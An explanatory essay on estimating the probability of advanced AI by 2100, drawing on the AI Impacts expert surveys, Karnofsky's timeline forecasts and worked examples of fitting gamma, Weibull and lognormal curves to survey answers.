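# Estimating the probability of advanced AI by 2100 from expert surveys, models and judgement

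## What a probability by 2100 means and how one is built

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence often give the probability that it will arrive by a certain date, such as a 10% chance by 2036 or a 50% chance by 2060. Grant-makers and policy analysts use these figures to judge how early to prepare. The evidence comes from surveys of AI researchers and from models that extrapolate from trends in computing or from the history of the field. Forecasters then have to judge how much weight to give each.

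Holden Karnofsky's widely read *AI Timelines* (2021) put the chance of "transformative AI" at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had produced many of the technical reports he drew on. The two-thirds figure, which he called his "overall conclusion", did not come directly from any survey respondent or model. The inputs he listed for 2100 were about 70%, 80% and 20%.

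### The event

Forecasters estimate probabilities for at least four milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, though definitions vary. Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* gives the Industrial Revolution as the most recent event of that size.

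HLMI and FAOL come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an even chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116, based on the 2023 round. The probability by 2100 is therefore above one half for HLMI and below one half for FAOL, so the choice of milestone alone can decide the answer for 2100. Yet a world in which machines can do every task is hard to tell apart from one in which they can do every occupation, and Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap.

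Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption, but summaries sometimes miss this. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The survey had instructed respondents to disregard adoption.

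Karnofsky also uses a survey about one event to estimate the probability of another. The survey covers human-level machine intelligence, but his estimate is for transformative AI, by which he chiefly means systems that can automate the human work behind scientific and technological progress. He justifies this by arguing that an achievement cannot be more likely than an easier one it includes. If machines that can do everything are at least as capable as machines that can automate science, the survey figure should, if anything, be too low for his purpose.

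### The curve behind a date

Suppose a researcher gives some milestone a 15% chance of being reached by 2040, 30% by 2050 and 50% by 2070. A line through these points is a cumulative distribution, which gives, for each year, the probability that the milestone has been reached by then. The curve cannot fall, since anything that has happened by 2050 has also happened by 2070. The median is the year in which the curve reaches 50%, here 2070.

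The hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Between 2050 and 2070 the researcher's curve climbs 20 points, or one point a year on average. The hazard is higher than 1%, because that one point comes out of a shrinking remainder: 70% of the probability is still open in 2050 and only 50% in 2070. If the curve stands at F and the hazard stays at h for n years, the curve ends at

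1 − (1 − F) × (1 − h)^n

and the value of h that carries 30% to 50% in 20 years is about 1.7%.

The researcher may also believe that the milestone might never come. Karnofsky acknowledges in a footnote that the answer to his question about timing could be "Never". If she gives "never" a 20% probability, her curve levels off at 80%. Anyone who quotes her forecast on the condition that the milestone does eventually arrive has to divide each of her probabilities by 0.8. The median then moves to the year in which her original curve reached 40%. If the curve rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2070, that year is about 2060, ten years earlier than her original median, although her beliefs have not changed.

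The tail is the part of the curve beyond the last date or probability in the questions. Her tail begins in 2070, so it includes 2100.

### Why a median does not settle the matter

A second researcher gives the same three answers but sees no permanent obstacle. He expects a constant hazard of 3% a year from 2070 onward. The two researchers' curves are as follows.

| Probability by | First researcher | Second researcher |
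|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 15% | 15% |
| 2050 | 30% | 30% |
| 2070 | 50% | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% | 80% |
| 2150 | 75% | 96% |
| Any date | 80% | 100% |

The second researcher's figure for 2100 is 1 − 0.5 × 0.97^30, or 80%. The first researcher's 65% corresponds to an average hazard of about 1.2% a year after 2070, and her hazard keeps shrinking. Her odds are a little under two to one, and his are four to one. Someone who saw only their answers could not tell them apart. A median of 2070 guarantees only that the probability by 2100 is at least 50%.

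Uncertainty about how hard the problem is can be enough to make the hazard fall over time, even with many people working on the technology. Suppose a forecaster thinks the problem is equally likely to be easy, with a hazard of 5% a year, or hard, with a hazard of 0.5%. Her overall hazard starts at 2.75%. After 40 years without success, the easy case is much less credible and her overall hazard is about 1.1%, although the problem itself did not get harder in either case. Karnofsky's figures also imply a falling hazard. Going from 10% by 2036 to 50% by 2060 requires a hazard of about 2.4% a year (somewhat less, because he wrote "more than" 10%), and going from there to two thirds by 2100 requires only about 1%.

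Published curves can cross, so ranking forecasts by their medians can give the wrong order at the end of the century. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 ESPAI answers and compared the earlier HLMI curve with one of his own that merges HLMI and FAOL. The HLMI curve reaches 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. The merged curve reaches these levels in 2048, 2073 and 2103, so its median is 26 years later but it reaches 80% seven years sooner. The two curves differ in the event and in the method of pooling respondents, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tail.

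### Interpolation and extrapolation

Interpolation estimates a value between two answers, and extrapolation estimates one beyond the last answer. Because a cumulative probability cannot fall over time, an interpolated value must lie between the answers on either side of it. The first researcher gave 30% for 2050 and 50% for 2070, so a guess of 40% for 2060 is wrong by at most 10 points. For 2100, her three answers imply only that the probability is at least 50%. Her 20% probability that advanced AI never arrives limits it to 80%, but few questionnaires would have revealed that figure.

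The ESPAI includes both situations. Half of the respondents estimated the probability for a given date (fixed-years questions), and the other half estimated the date for a given probability (fixed-probabilities questions). For HLMI, AI Impacts set the fixed years at 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. The table shows the median answers that Adamczewski reports, converted to calendar years by counting from 2023.

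| Milestone and question form | Median answers | Position of 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, fixed years | 10% by 2033, 30% by 2043, 50% by 2063 | 37 years past the last date |
| HLMI, fixed probabilities | 10% by 2028, 50% by 2043, 90% by 2073 | past the 90% date |
| FAOL, fixed years | 0% by 2033, 2% by 2043, 10% by 2073 | 27 years past the last date |
| FAOL, fixed probabilities | 10% by 2063, 50% by 2093, 90% by 2123 | between the 50% and 90% dates |

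Only the bottom row allows interpolation, and a straight line there gives about 59% for 2100. The other rows require extrapolation, and the amount of probability left to assign is a better guide to the risk of a large error than the number of years. Someone who assigns 90% by 2073 can only give between 90% and 100% for 2100, while someone who assigns 10% by 2073 could give anywhere from 10% to 100%, even though both are extrapolating over the same 27 years.

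These are medians of separate questions, so a row may not describe any real person. Some respondents' last dates fall before 2100 and others' fall after it. The 85th-percentile answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was 100 years, or 2123, so a probability by 2100 for a respondent who gave that answer has to be interpolated. Adamczewski summarises the survey with probabilities for 2048 and 2103, which he reads from a constructed curve, and he notes that no expert answered a question about either year.

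### A degree of belief about a single event

A probability of advanced AI by 2100 is a degree of belief. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on many different days can count how often it rained, but this century happens only once, so there is no similar frequency to count. One way to make the probability concrete is to compare bets. Someone who puts it at two thirds should be indifferent between a prize that pays if the milestone arrives by 2100 and the same prize if a fair die lands on one of four chosen faces.

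In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky contrasts his forecast with election forecasts by the website FiveThirtyEight, which has hundreds of polls and a model of how well polls predicted past elections. He has no comparable data and no similar past forecasts to learn from, and he accepts that he must rely more on "intuition, guesswork and judgment". Good results on other questions help only a little. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasting platforms have a strong record on well-specified short-term questions, but that this does not guarantee accuracy on unprecedented events decades away.

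One outcome will not settle which forecaster was right. If the milestone arrives in 2085, a researcher who gave it a 65% chance and one who gave it 80% can both say they thought it likely.

We can still check whether the beliefs are consistent with each other. Karnofsky cites an inconsistency in the 2016 ESPAI, where the median date was about 2104 for machines that can automate AI research but about 2061 for HLMI, although AI research is one of the tasks that HLMI includes. Different subsets of respondents answered the two questions, so perhaps no individual gave contradictory answers, but the pooled answers cannot both be right. Karnofsky takes this mismatch as a sign that the researchers had not thought very hard about the questions. He still counts the survey as consistent with his own probabilities, "though potentially not very informative". That seems fair, because agreement with answers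 given without much thought is only weak support.

### The steps in order

A forecaster who starts from survey answers and wants a figure for 2100 has seven things to do.

1. Choose the survey. The milestone, the people who answered, the date and the form of the question all affect the result.
2. Fit a curve to each respondent's answers. This turns three points into a value for every year, including years that nobody asked about.
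3. Pool the respondents into one curve. Fitting comes first because, as Adamczewski explains, answers to fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions can enter a single estimate only as full distributions.
4. Check the result against direct questions, in which people give a probability for 2100 itself. One body to consult is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which follows the views of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and forecasters with strong records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the wave of April and May 2026.
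5. Bring the result up to date. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys alone, the median date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier.
6. Make separate estimates from models. These draw on other evidence, such as the cost of the computing needed to train AI systems, or the number of years people have already spent trying.
7. Combine the estimates. The forecaster decides how much weight each one deserves and whether they refer to the same event. Karnofsky's two thirds came out of this last step.

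## Choosing a survey and reading its questions

The ESPAI is a natural place to start, because AI Impacts has put almost identical questions to AI researchers in four waves since 2016.

### How the ESPAI works

AI Impacts chooses whom to survey by where they publish. For the 2016 and 2022 waves it contacted researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and in 2022 it wrote to a randomly chosen half of them. For 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and wrote to everyone whose address it could find. The change probably had little effect on the results. Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML had very similar opinions to the full sample.

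AI Impacts collected about 21,800 names for the 2023 wave and found email addresses for 20,066. Of these addresses, 1,607 failed, and 2,778 of the remaining 18,459 people replied, a response rate of 15%. Before the main mailing, AI Impacts offered $50 to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%, to test whether payment would increase the response rate. The group offered $50 replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts offered the money to everyone.

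AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth wave in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, listed on its website as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023, and 2,052 (10%) replied. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

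No participant answers every question, because AI Impacts gives most questions to a random subset of participants. This keeps the survey short and lets AI Impacts try several wordings of a question. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI and 774 answered the one about FAOL. Because the questions were assigned at random, a large difference between the two sets of answers is almost certainly due to the questions rather than to differences between the two groups of people.

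Both questions tell participants to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member. The FAOL question defines what it means for an occupation to be fully automatable, then asks when all occupations will be. Only the HLMI question tells participants to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

| Wave | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap |
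|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Some sources, including Portfolio.hu, give 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 wave. AI Impacts originally published that date, but Grace and colleagues later got 2060 from the same survey answers after small changes to their code and data cleaning.

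Each date in the table is the year in which the average of the respondents' fitted curves reaches 50%. The median answer can be quite different. In the 2016 wave, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was 100 years, or 2116. The averaged curve reaches 50% in 2136.

In the 2024 wave, the 50% date for FAOL is 2098, the first time it has fallen before 2100, so the averaged curve now gives slightly better than even odds of FAOL by the end of the century. We shouldn't make much of this, because a modest change in the analysis could move the date past 2100 again.

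### Why tasks and occupations get different dates

An occupation is either a complex task or a collection of tasks, so if HLMI is achieved, FAOL should be achieved too, or nearly so. For example, once machines can do everything a surgeon does better and more cheaply than a person, they should be able to do the whole job, leaving aside the human advantages that both questions exclude. FAOL should therefore be about as likely as HLMI by any given year, or more likely.

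The answers are the other way round, with the 2023 wave's median fixed-years answers for 2043 at 30% for HLMI and only 2% for FAOL. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether respondents really expect machines that surpass people at everything to go unused for several generations, even while AI systems also do the AI research. Perhaps no individual researcher believes this. But respondents were assigned one question or the other at random, so the two groups should hold much the same beliefs on average, and at least one set of answers must be a poor guide to those beliefs.

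Grace and colleagues cannot say what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. One is that the HLMI question assumed undisrupted science, while participants asked about FAOL could allow for a war or other disaster that stops research, which would make their dates later. Let p be the probability that science continues undisturbed until 2043. Someone who gives HLMI a 30% chance on that assumption, and thinks HLMI implies FAOL, should give FAOL at least p × 30%. If their answer for FAOL is 2%, p can be at most about 7%. So this difference could explain the whole gap only if researchers thought a major disruption within 20 years was at least about 93% likely.

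The order of the questions may matter more. Before the FAOL question, participants estimated dates for four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They also had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and give a date for it. The most common suggestions were in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences and healthcare. Anyone who has just given a late date for mathematicians cannot consistently give an earlier one for all occupations. Participants did not have to name such an occupation before the HLMI question. If this is the explanation, the FAOL answers could be more carefully considered, or the examples could have pushed people too far towards late dates.

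Participants may also have read the two questions differently. Based on testing the questions, Grace and colleagues think some people may include physical work when they picture an occupation but not when they picture a task. Others may have answered the FAOL question as if it were about when employers will adopt the machines, although the question includes an instruction not to.

Participants also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Grace and colleagues extrapolated these rates of progress and got a median of 19 years. This is close to the 24 years that participants gave for HLMI when asked directly, and far from the 93 years for FAOL. It is only weak support for the earlier date, because HLMI needs every area to reach human level, including the slowest, while the median describes a typical one.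 But the calculation also ignores any acceleration, which would bring the date forward.

A survey could test the effect of question order by asking some participants about FAOL without the list of occupations, and others about HLMI after the list. Until one does, the evidence does not settle whether a forecaster should use only the HLMI date. The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates narrows to 56 years in the 2024 wave, but this is still longer than the 18 years its respondents expected to wait for an even chance of HLMI.

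### Asking for a date or a probability

The ESPAI's two question forms also produce different dates. When asked about the job of retail salesperson, half the participants say when the chance that machines can do it will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate that chance for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Each participant gets the same form throughout the survey.

Suppose one researcher, asked for dates, answers 5, 15 and 40 years, and another, asked for probabilities, answers 20%, 40% and 80%. (These numbers are invented.) The first reaches 50% after 15 years. The second is still at 40% after 20 years, and a straight line between her last two answers reaches 50% between years 27 and 28. If the form of the question made no difference, large groups asked in the two ways would not differ like this on average.

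The two question formats produce different dates. In 2023 the 50% date for HLMI was 2040 (17 years away) for the half of the sample who gave dates, and 2057 (34 years away) for the half who gave probabilities for fixed years. Fixed-years questions also led to later dates in 2016 and 2022.

Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The published date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between two groups whose dates are 17 years apart, a gap larger than the shift between the 2022 and 2023 waves. A survey that used only one form could appear to show a change of opinion when nobody had changed their mind.

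The two forms may get different answers because they suggest different things to the respondent. Someone who is asked when the probability will reach 90% may assume that it will. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that the event never happens, no year is a correct answer. A few participants wrote "never" or "infinity", which AI Impacts recorded as 100 million years. Others may have given a date anyway. The fixed-years form avoids this problem because she can keep all her probabilities at 80% or below. But its dates may influence her too. A participant who sees 10, 20 and 40 years might assume that these are the years in which something interesting happens, and spread her probability over them.

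Most fixed-years questions end at 50 years, and the HLMI question ends at 40 only because of a mistake in an earlier survey. AI Impacts has kept the 40-year endpoint so that the survey waves remain comparable.

### Who is missing

Sampling researchers who publish at leading venues used to be a reasonable way to find the people building the most advanced systems, but it has become less reliable. According to Portfolio.hu, the 2024 wave's researchers think their survey probably under-represents staff at frontier AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues it samples from. If these staff know about progress that others have not yet seen, their absence could make the survey's dates too late. However, the staff also have commercial and personal reasons to be optimistic, so their absence might equally remove a bias. Sarma and colleagues worry that surveys of AI researchers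 may over-represent those who are optimistic about the field, which would make the dates too early.

Most of the people AI Impacts invites do not answer, and nobody can directly check whether they have the same opinions as those who do. Any difference can bias the results. Suppose respondents give an average probability of 50% for some date and everyone else would have given 40%. At a response rate of 15%, the average for everyone invited would be 41.5%, so the survey would overstate it by 8.5 points. Inviting twice as many people would reduce the random error but not this bias.

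A critic made this complaint in the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 results, and also questioned the expense. Paying 2,778 people $50 each comes to about $139,000. The critic proposed inviting a random sample of perhaps 4,000 researchers and offering them more, such as $100. A higher response rate would leave less room for bias. The plan might not save money, though, because the payments would exceed $139,000 if more than about 35% of the 4,000 accepted.

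Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that the cost was small compared with the policy decisions at stake, and that the critic had not estimated how large the bias might be. He added that non-response does less damage to comparisons between questions. If the same kinds of people fail to answer every time, we can still learn which tasks researchers expect machines to master first. This is a good defence of the survey, but it helps less with estimating a probability for 2100, which depends on the values of the answers as well as their order.

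Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that its 15% response rate is normal or high for a survey of this size. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. A more recent survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues, had a 4% response rate. These comparisons show that AI Impacts did its job competently, but other surveys with low response rates could be biased too, so the people who ignored the invitation may still hold different views from those who accepted it.

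Her evidence on how people took part is more useful. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so recipients could not easily use their views about risk to decide whether to take part. Only about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Of those who answered at least one, 95% reached the last page. Participants answered 96% of the ordinary questions they saw, and 90% answered even the most skipped one, which asked when the job of AI researcher could be automated. We can therefore largely rule out that sceptics started the survey and gave up.

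AI Impacts accepts that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of the group. A group this small cannot move the average very far, even if its views are very unusual. If its members gave HLMI an 80% chance by 2047, when the average for all respondents was 50%, the average without them would be about 47%.

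Response rates also differed between groups. Women responded at about 66% of the overall rate, though they make up only around a tenth of the researchers. People who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate, and they expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than other respondents. If they were half of the invited researchers, they would be 42% of the respondents, and correcting for the missing 8 points would bring the expected date forward by roughly one year, which is small compared with the effects of wording.

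Most of Grace's replies concern the survey's findings on human extinction. For example, she shows that respondents who had hardly thought about the social impact of such machines gave the same median risk as everyone else. This supports the extinction figure, but it does not show whether people with little interest in the subject would give the same dates. Her points about the vague invitation and the low drop-out rate apply to both the extinction figure and the dates.

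### Expertise in AI and skill at forecasting

AI researchers know the technology, but they have no special training in forecasting. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this and cite earlier research in which subject experts forecast poorly. Their own data show some signs of the problem. In 2023, 196 participants (7%) gave at least one set of answers in which an event was less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. AI Impacts removed those answers. The remaining forecasts are so widely spread that most must be far from the truth.

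A group's average estimate can be accurate even when its members' estimates are not, because guesses that are too early partly cancel guesses that are too late. But this works only for errors that differ from person to person. The wording of the FAOL question and the choice between asking for dates and asking for probabilities both seem to have shifted a large part of the group in the same direction, so averaging over more people cannot remove these effects.

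For the same reason, a large sample can give a false impression of certainty. The 2023 wave has a narrower confidence interval around its average curve than the 2022 wave, but this only means we know the average opinion more precisely. The researchers did not agree with each other more, and each could still be very unsure.

Grace answers in the *FAQ* that policymakers have to act on some guess about the future, and that asking many well-informed people is better than relying on the unstated assumptions of whoever makes the decision. She recommends treating the results as rough estimates. I think this is about right for the ESPAI, because it is reasonable evidence that many researchers take HLMI this century seriously, but poor evidence for choosing between, say, 70% and 80%.

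### Older and smaller surveys

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 for *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016). They also used the term HLMI, but defined it as a machine that does no worse than an ordinary person in most professions. This is much less demanding than the ESPAI's definition, and the shared name causes mistakes. For example, Sarma and colleagues apply the older definition to the ESPAI's results when they describe the gap between HLMI and FAOL.

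Across all four groups, the median date was 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. The means were later, at 2081 and 2183, because participants could choose any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers have a large effect on a mean. Participants could also tick "never", which can be ranked after every date when finding a median but can't be included in a mean.

A survey's choice of respondents can affect the late dates more than the middle ones, and the late dates matter most for estimating the probability by 2100. The median date for a 90% chance was 2065 among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence and 2093 among members of the Greek association for AI. Their median dates for a 50% chance were only ten years apart, at 2040 and 2050.

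In 2019 Zhang and colleagues wrote to 2,652 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, and 524 (about 20%) took part. Their survey closely resembles the ESPAI, but it had a somewhat higher response rate and a much smaller sample.

In a far more recent poll, from October 2026, the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% thought that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. Only 3.9% thought it impossible.

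In total, 66% of these researchers believed that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. That figure is the share of people who chose either answer, not a probability, and each of them might have been anywhere from fairly confident to almost certain. The sample is also small. Even if it were perfectly random, the 22.3% would have a margin of error of about 8 points. The definition of AGI leaves out physical work, so someone could believe that AGI exists and still expect HLMI to take decades.

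### What to check before using a survey

Five facts about a survey determine what it can contribute to an estimate for 2100.

| | ESPAI, 2024 wave | Müller and Bostrom | Cybernews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | every task (HLMI) or every occupation (FAOL), better and more cheaply | most professions, as well as a typical human | many intellectual tasks, as well as a well-trained person |
| Population | authors at six leading venues | four groups, including conference participants | 103 authors of AI papers |
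| Question form | dates for half, probabilities for half | dates, with a "never" option | choice between periods |
| Date of answers | December 2024 | 2012–13 | October 2026 |
| Condition | no major disruption to science (HLMI only) | no major disruption to science | none reported |

A survey about a harder event than the one being forecast gives a minimum for the forecast's probability, while a survey about an easier event gives only a maximum. Karnofsky could use the probability of HLMI as a minimum for that of transformative AI because HLMI is harder to achieve. Müller and Bostrom's survey asked about an easier event than the ESPAI's HLMI, so its dates can put an upper limit on the probability of the ESPAI's HLMI but cannot show that this probability is high.

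When judging a survey's population, it helps to check who was invited as well as who replied. Even with a high response rate among people who attend conferences on artificial general intelligence, we would still learn mainly about attendees of such conferences. It also helps to have results from both forms of the question. If a survey has only fixed-probabilities questions, the ESPAI suggests that fixed-years questions would have given considerably later dates.

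The date when people answered a survey matters more than the date when its results were published. AI Impacts published its latest results in September 2026, but the respondents had seen no AI systems released after December 2024.

A condition has to be removed before the figure can describe the actual future. Suppose a survey implies an 80% chance of HLMI by 2100 if science continues without major disruption. A forecaster who thinks there is a 10% chance of such a disruption, and that it would halve the probability of HLMI, should calculate

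0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%

The correction is small here, but it would be much larger for anyone who expects a long war or an effective ban on AI research. If a forecaster has already lowered the survey's figure to allow for such events, making the correction again would count them twice.

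## Fitting a curve to the answers and extending it to 2100

AI Impacts fits a curve to each ESPAI respondent's three answers about a milestone. Respondents never see this curve, so they can't object if it misrepresents what they think.

Most of the examples below use the 2023 median answers to the fixed-years HLMI question as if they came from one respondent. She gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. Her last answer is for 2063, so the curve must be extended 37 years to reach 2100.

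### The gamma curve

Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each respondent's answers. If t is the number of years since the survey, its density is

f(t) = t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) × θ^k)

and the probability that the milestone has arrived by year t is the area under f from 0 to t. The scale, θ, stretches the curve along the time axis, and the shape, k, sets how evenly the probability spreads out. Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total area equal 1.

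The two parameters also determine the hazard. When k is 1, the hazard is constant at about 1/θ a year. When k is above 1, the hazard starts at zero and rises towards 1/θ, and when k is below 1, it falls towards 1/θ. The total area under every gamma curve is 1, so each curve implies that the milestone will certainly arrive eventually.

A curve with two parameters can match two answers, but usually not three. In the fixed-probabilities form, the median dates for FAOL are 40, 70 and 100 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Stretching a curve doesn't change the ratio between its dates, so the ratio of 70 to 40 determines k, and k then determines the 90% date. A gamma curve that matches the first two answers reaches 90% after about 112 years instead of 100. Sometimes the third answer is close to the curve anyway. The corresponding dates for HLMI are 5, 20 and 50 years, and a gamma curve through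 the first two comes within three years of the third.

Our respondent's answers are harder to match with a gamma curve, because its hazard can rise or fall over time but not both. The answers imply a hazard that rises from about 1.1% a year in the first decade to 2.5% in the second, then falls to 1.7% in the 20 years after that.

### Choosing the closest curve

When no gamma curve passes through all three answers, the analyst needs a rule for choosing the closest one. Such a rule is a loss function, a formula that scores how badly a curve misses. If p is the respondent's probability at one of the three points and q is the curve's, the two candidates are

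squared error = Σ (p − q)²

log loss = −Σ [p × log q + (1 − p) × log(1 − q)]

where Σ means adding up the three points. Dividing the squared error by three gives the mean squared error, which selects the same curve. AI Impacts' analyses have used squared error. For our respondent, this selects a gamma curve that passes through about 13%, 27% and 51%.

Squared error gives a ten-point miss the same weight anywhere on the curve, which Adamczewski argues is a mistake. In one of his examples, a respondent gives an event a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted gamma curve gives it 99.98%. This miss adds about as much squared error as a second one, where the curve gives 60% and the respondent answered 50%. But the first miss changes odds of 9 to 1 into odds of about 5,000 to 1, which almost eliminates the respondent's doubt that the event will happen in time. Log loss penalises the first miss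 about 26 times as heavily as the second, after subtracting the loss that even a perfect fit would have.

Adamczewski found that when minimising squared error gave a poor fit, it tended to match two of the respondent's answers and miss the third badly, and the third was always the answer for 10% or 90%. He judges that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor for this reason. This matters for 2100 because a respondent's 90% date is often the closest thing to an answer about the end of the century. However, most of the squared-error fits were close to the log-loss fits, and the choice of loss function made hardly any difference when he pooled all the respondents.

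### Curves that pass through every answer

A good theory could justify overriding what a respondent wrote. For example, if experts thought of the waiting time as the sum of many small independent delays, an analyst might reasonably insist on a bell curve. Adamczewski knows of no strong argument like this for the gamma or any other family, and the earlier analyses included none.

He therefore replaced the gamma with interpolation-based curves, which pass exactly through any number of answers and keep a simple, smooth shape. He keeps the full mathematics private but has published the fitted curves and the analysis code. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* invites readers to use the code for their own analyses.

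He also tried the Weibull distribution, which has two parameters, and the generalised gamma, which has three. After many trials he concluded, without a proof, that the generalised gamma can't match every possible set of three answers, even though it has as many parameters as there are answers. None of these families changed the pooled curve much. He thinks this is because most of the gamma fits were already acceptable, but admits he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small.

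This is good evidence that the choice of curve family matters little in the years the answers cover, but weaker evidence about 2100. At least half of the respondents who gave dates for HLMI put its 90% date at 2073 or earlier, so no curve that fits their answers can move their figure for 2100 by more than 10 points. Those who gave probabilities assigned HLMI only 55% on average by 2063, so the curve determines how many of the other 45 points fall before 2100. For FAOL the average was 25% by 2073, which leaves 75 points.

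Every family of curves that Adamczewski tried assigns all of these points to some future date. If some of them should be assigned to "never", every family makes the same error, and comparing the families cannot reveal it. The dates can also be very distant. For example, the pooled gamma curve for FAOL does not reach 80% until 2843.

### One respondent, five curves

To see how much the choice of curve family matters for a single person, we can extend our respondent's answers in several ways. Counting from 2023, 2100 is year 77.

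The simplest method is to hold the last interval's hazard constant. Between 2043 and 2063, her probability that HLMI has still not arrived falls from 70% to 50%. If it keeps shrinking at this rate, it is five sevenths as large after every 20 years, and 37 years contain 1.85 such periods. The probability by 2100 is

1 − 0.5 × (0.5/0.7)^(37/20) = 73%

A lognormal curve assumes that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a normal distribution. We fit the curve to her last two answers, 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40 years. In a normal distribution, 30% falls 0.524 standard deviations below the centre and 50% falls at the centre. The natural logarithms of 20 and 40 differ by 0.693, so one standard deviation is 0.693/0.524, or 1.32. The year 2100 is 77 years away, and the logarithm of 77 is 0.655 above that of 40. This is 0.50 standard deviations above the centre, which gives a 69% probability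 by 2100.

A Weibull curve has the formula

F(t) = 1 − e^(−(t/b)^a)

where a sets its shape and b its scale. For a curve through her first and last answers, the quantity (t/b)^a must be 0.105 after 10 years and 0.693 after 40. It grows by a factor of 6.58 while the time grows by a factor of 4, so a is log 6.58 / log 4, or 1.36. By year 77 the quantity has reached 0.693 × (77/40)^1.36, or 1.69, and the probability is 1 − e^(−1.69), or 82%.

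The table also includes the gamma curve with the smallest squared error, and a constant-hazard curve for a respondent who thinks there is a 30% chance that HLMI never arrives.

| Curve | 2033 | 2043 | 2063 | Hazard in 2100 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her answers | 10% | 30% | 50% | – | – |
| Weibull, first and last answers | 10% | 24% | 50% | 2.9% | 82% |
| Gamma, smallest squared error | 13% | 27% | 51% | 2.2% | 78% |
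| Constant hazard after 2043 | 10% | 30% | 50% | 1.7% | 73% |
| Lognormal, last two answers | 15% | 30% | 50% | 1.1% | 69% |
| Constant hazard, 30% never | 10% | 30% | 50% | 0.5% | 64% |

The order of the results follows from how each curve's hazard changes over time. This Weibull curve's hazard never stops rising, the gamma's rises and then levels off, and the lognormal's is already falling by 2063. A forecaster who doesn't know which family to choose can therefore ask the easier question of whether the respondent would expect HLMI to become more or less likely each year if it had not arrived by 2063.

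The choice of which answers to match can matter as much as the choice of curve family. A Weibull curve through her last two answers gives 73% instead of 82%, because those two answers imply a slightly falling hazard. It also gives 17% for 2033, well above her answer of 10%. This is probably the better compromise for estimating the probability by 2100, since her later answers are closer to that date. For a probability by 2030, it would be better to match her 2033 answer.

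### The chance that it never happens

The 64% in the last row comes from giving the curve a ceiling. If our respondent gives "never" 30%, her curve can't rise above 70%. In 2043 it is 40 points below the ceiling and in 2063 it is 20 points below, so the gap halves every 20 years. After another 37 years it has shrunk to

20 × 0.5^(37/20) = 5.5 points

and 70 minus 5.5 is 64%, to the nearest point.

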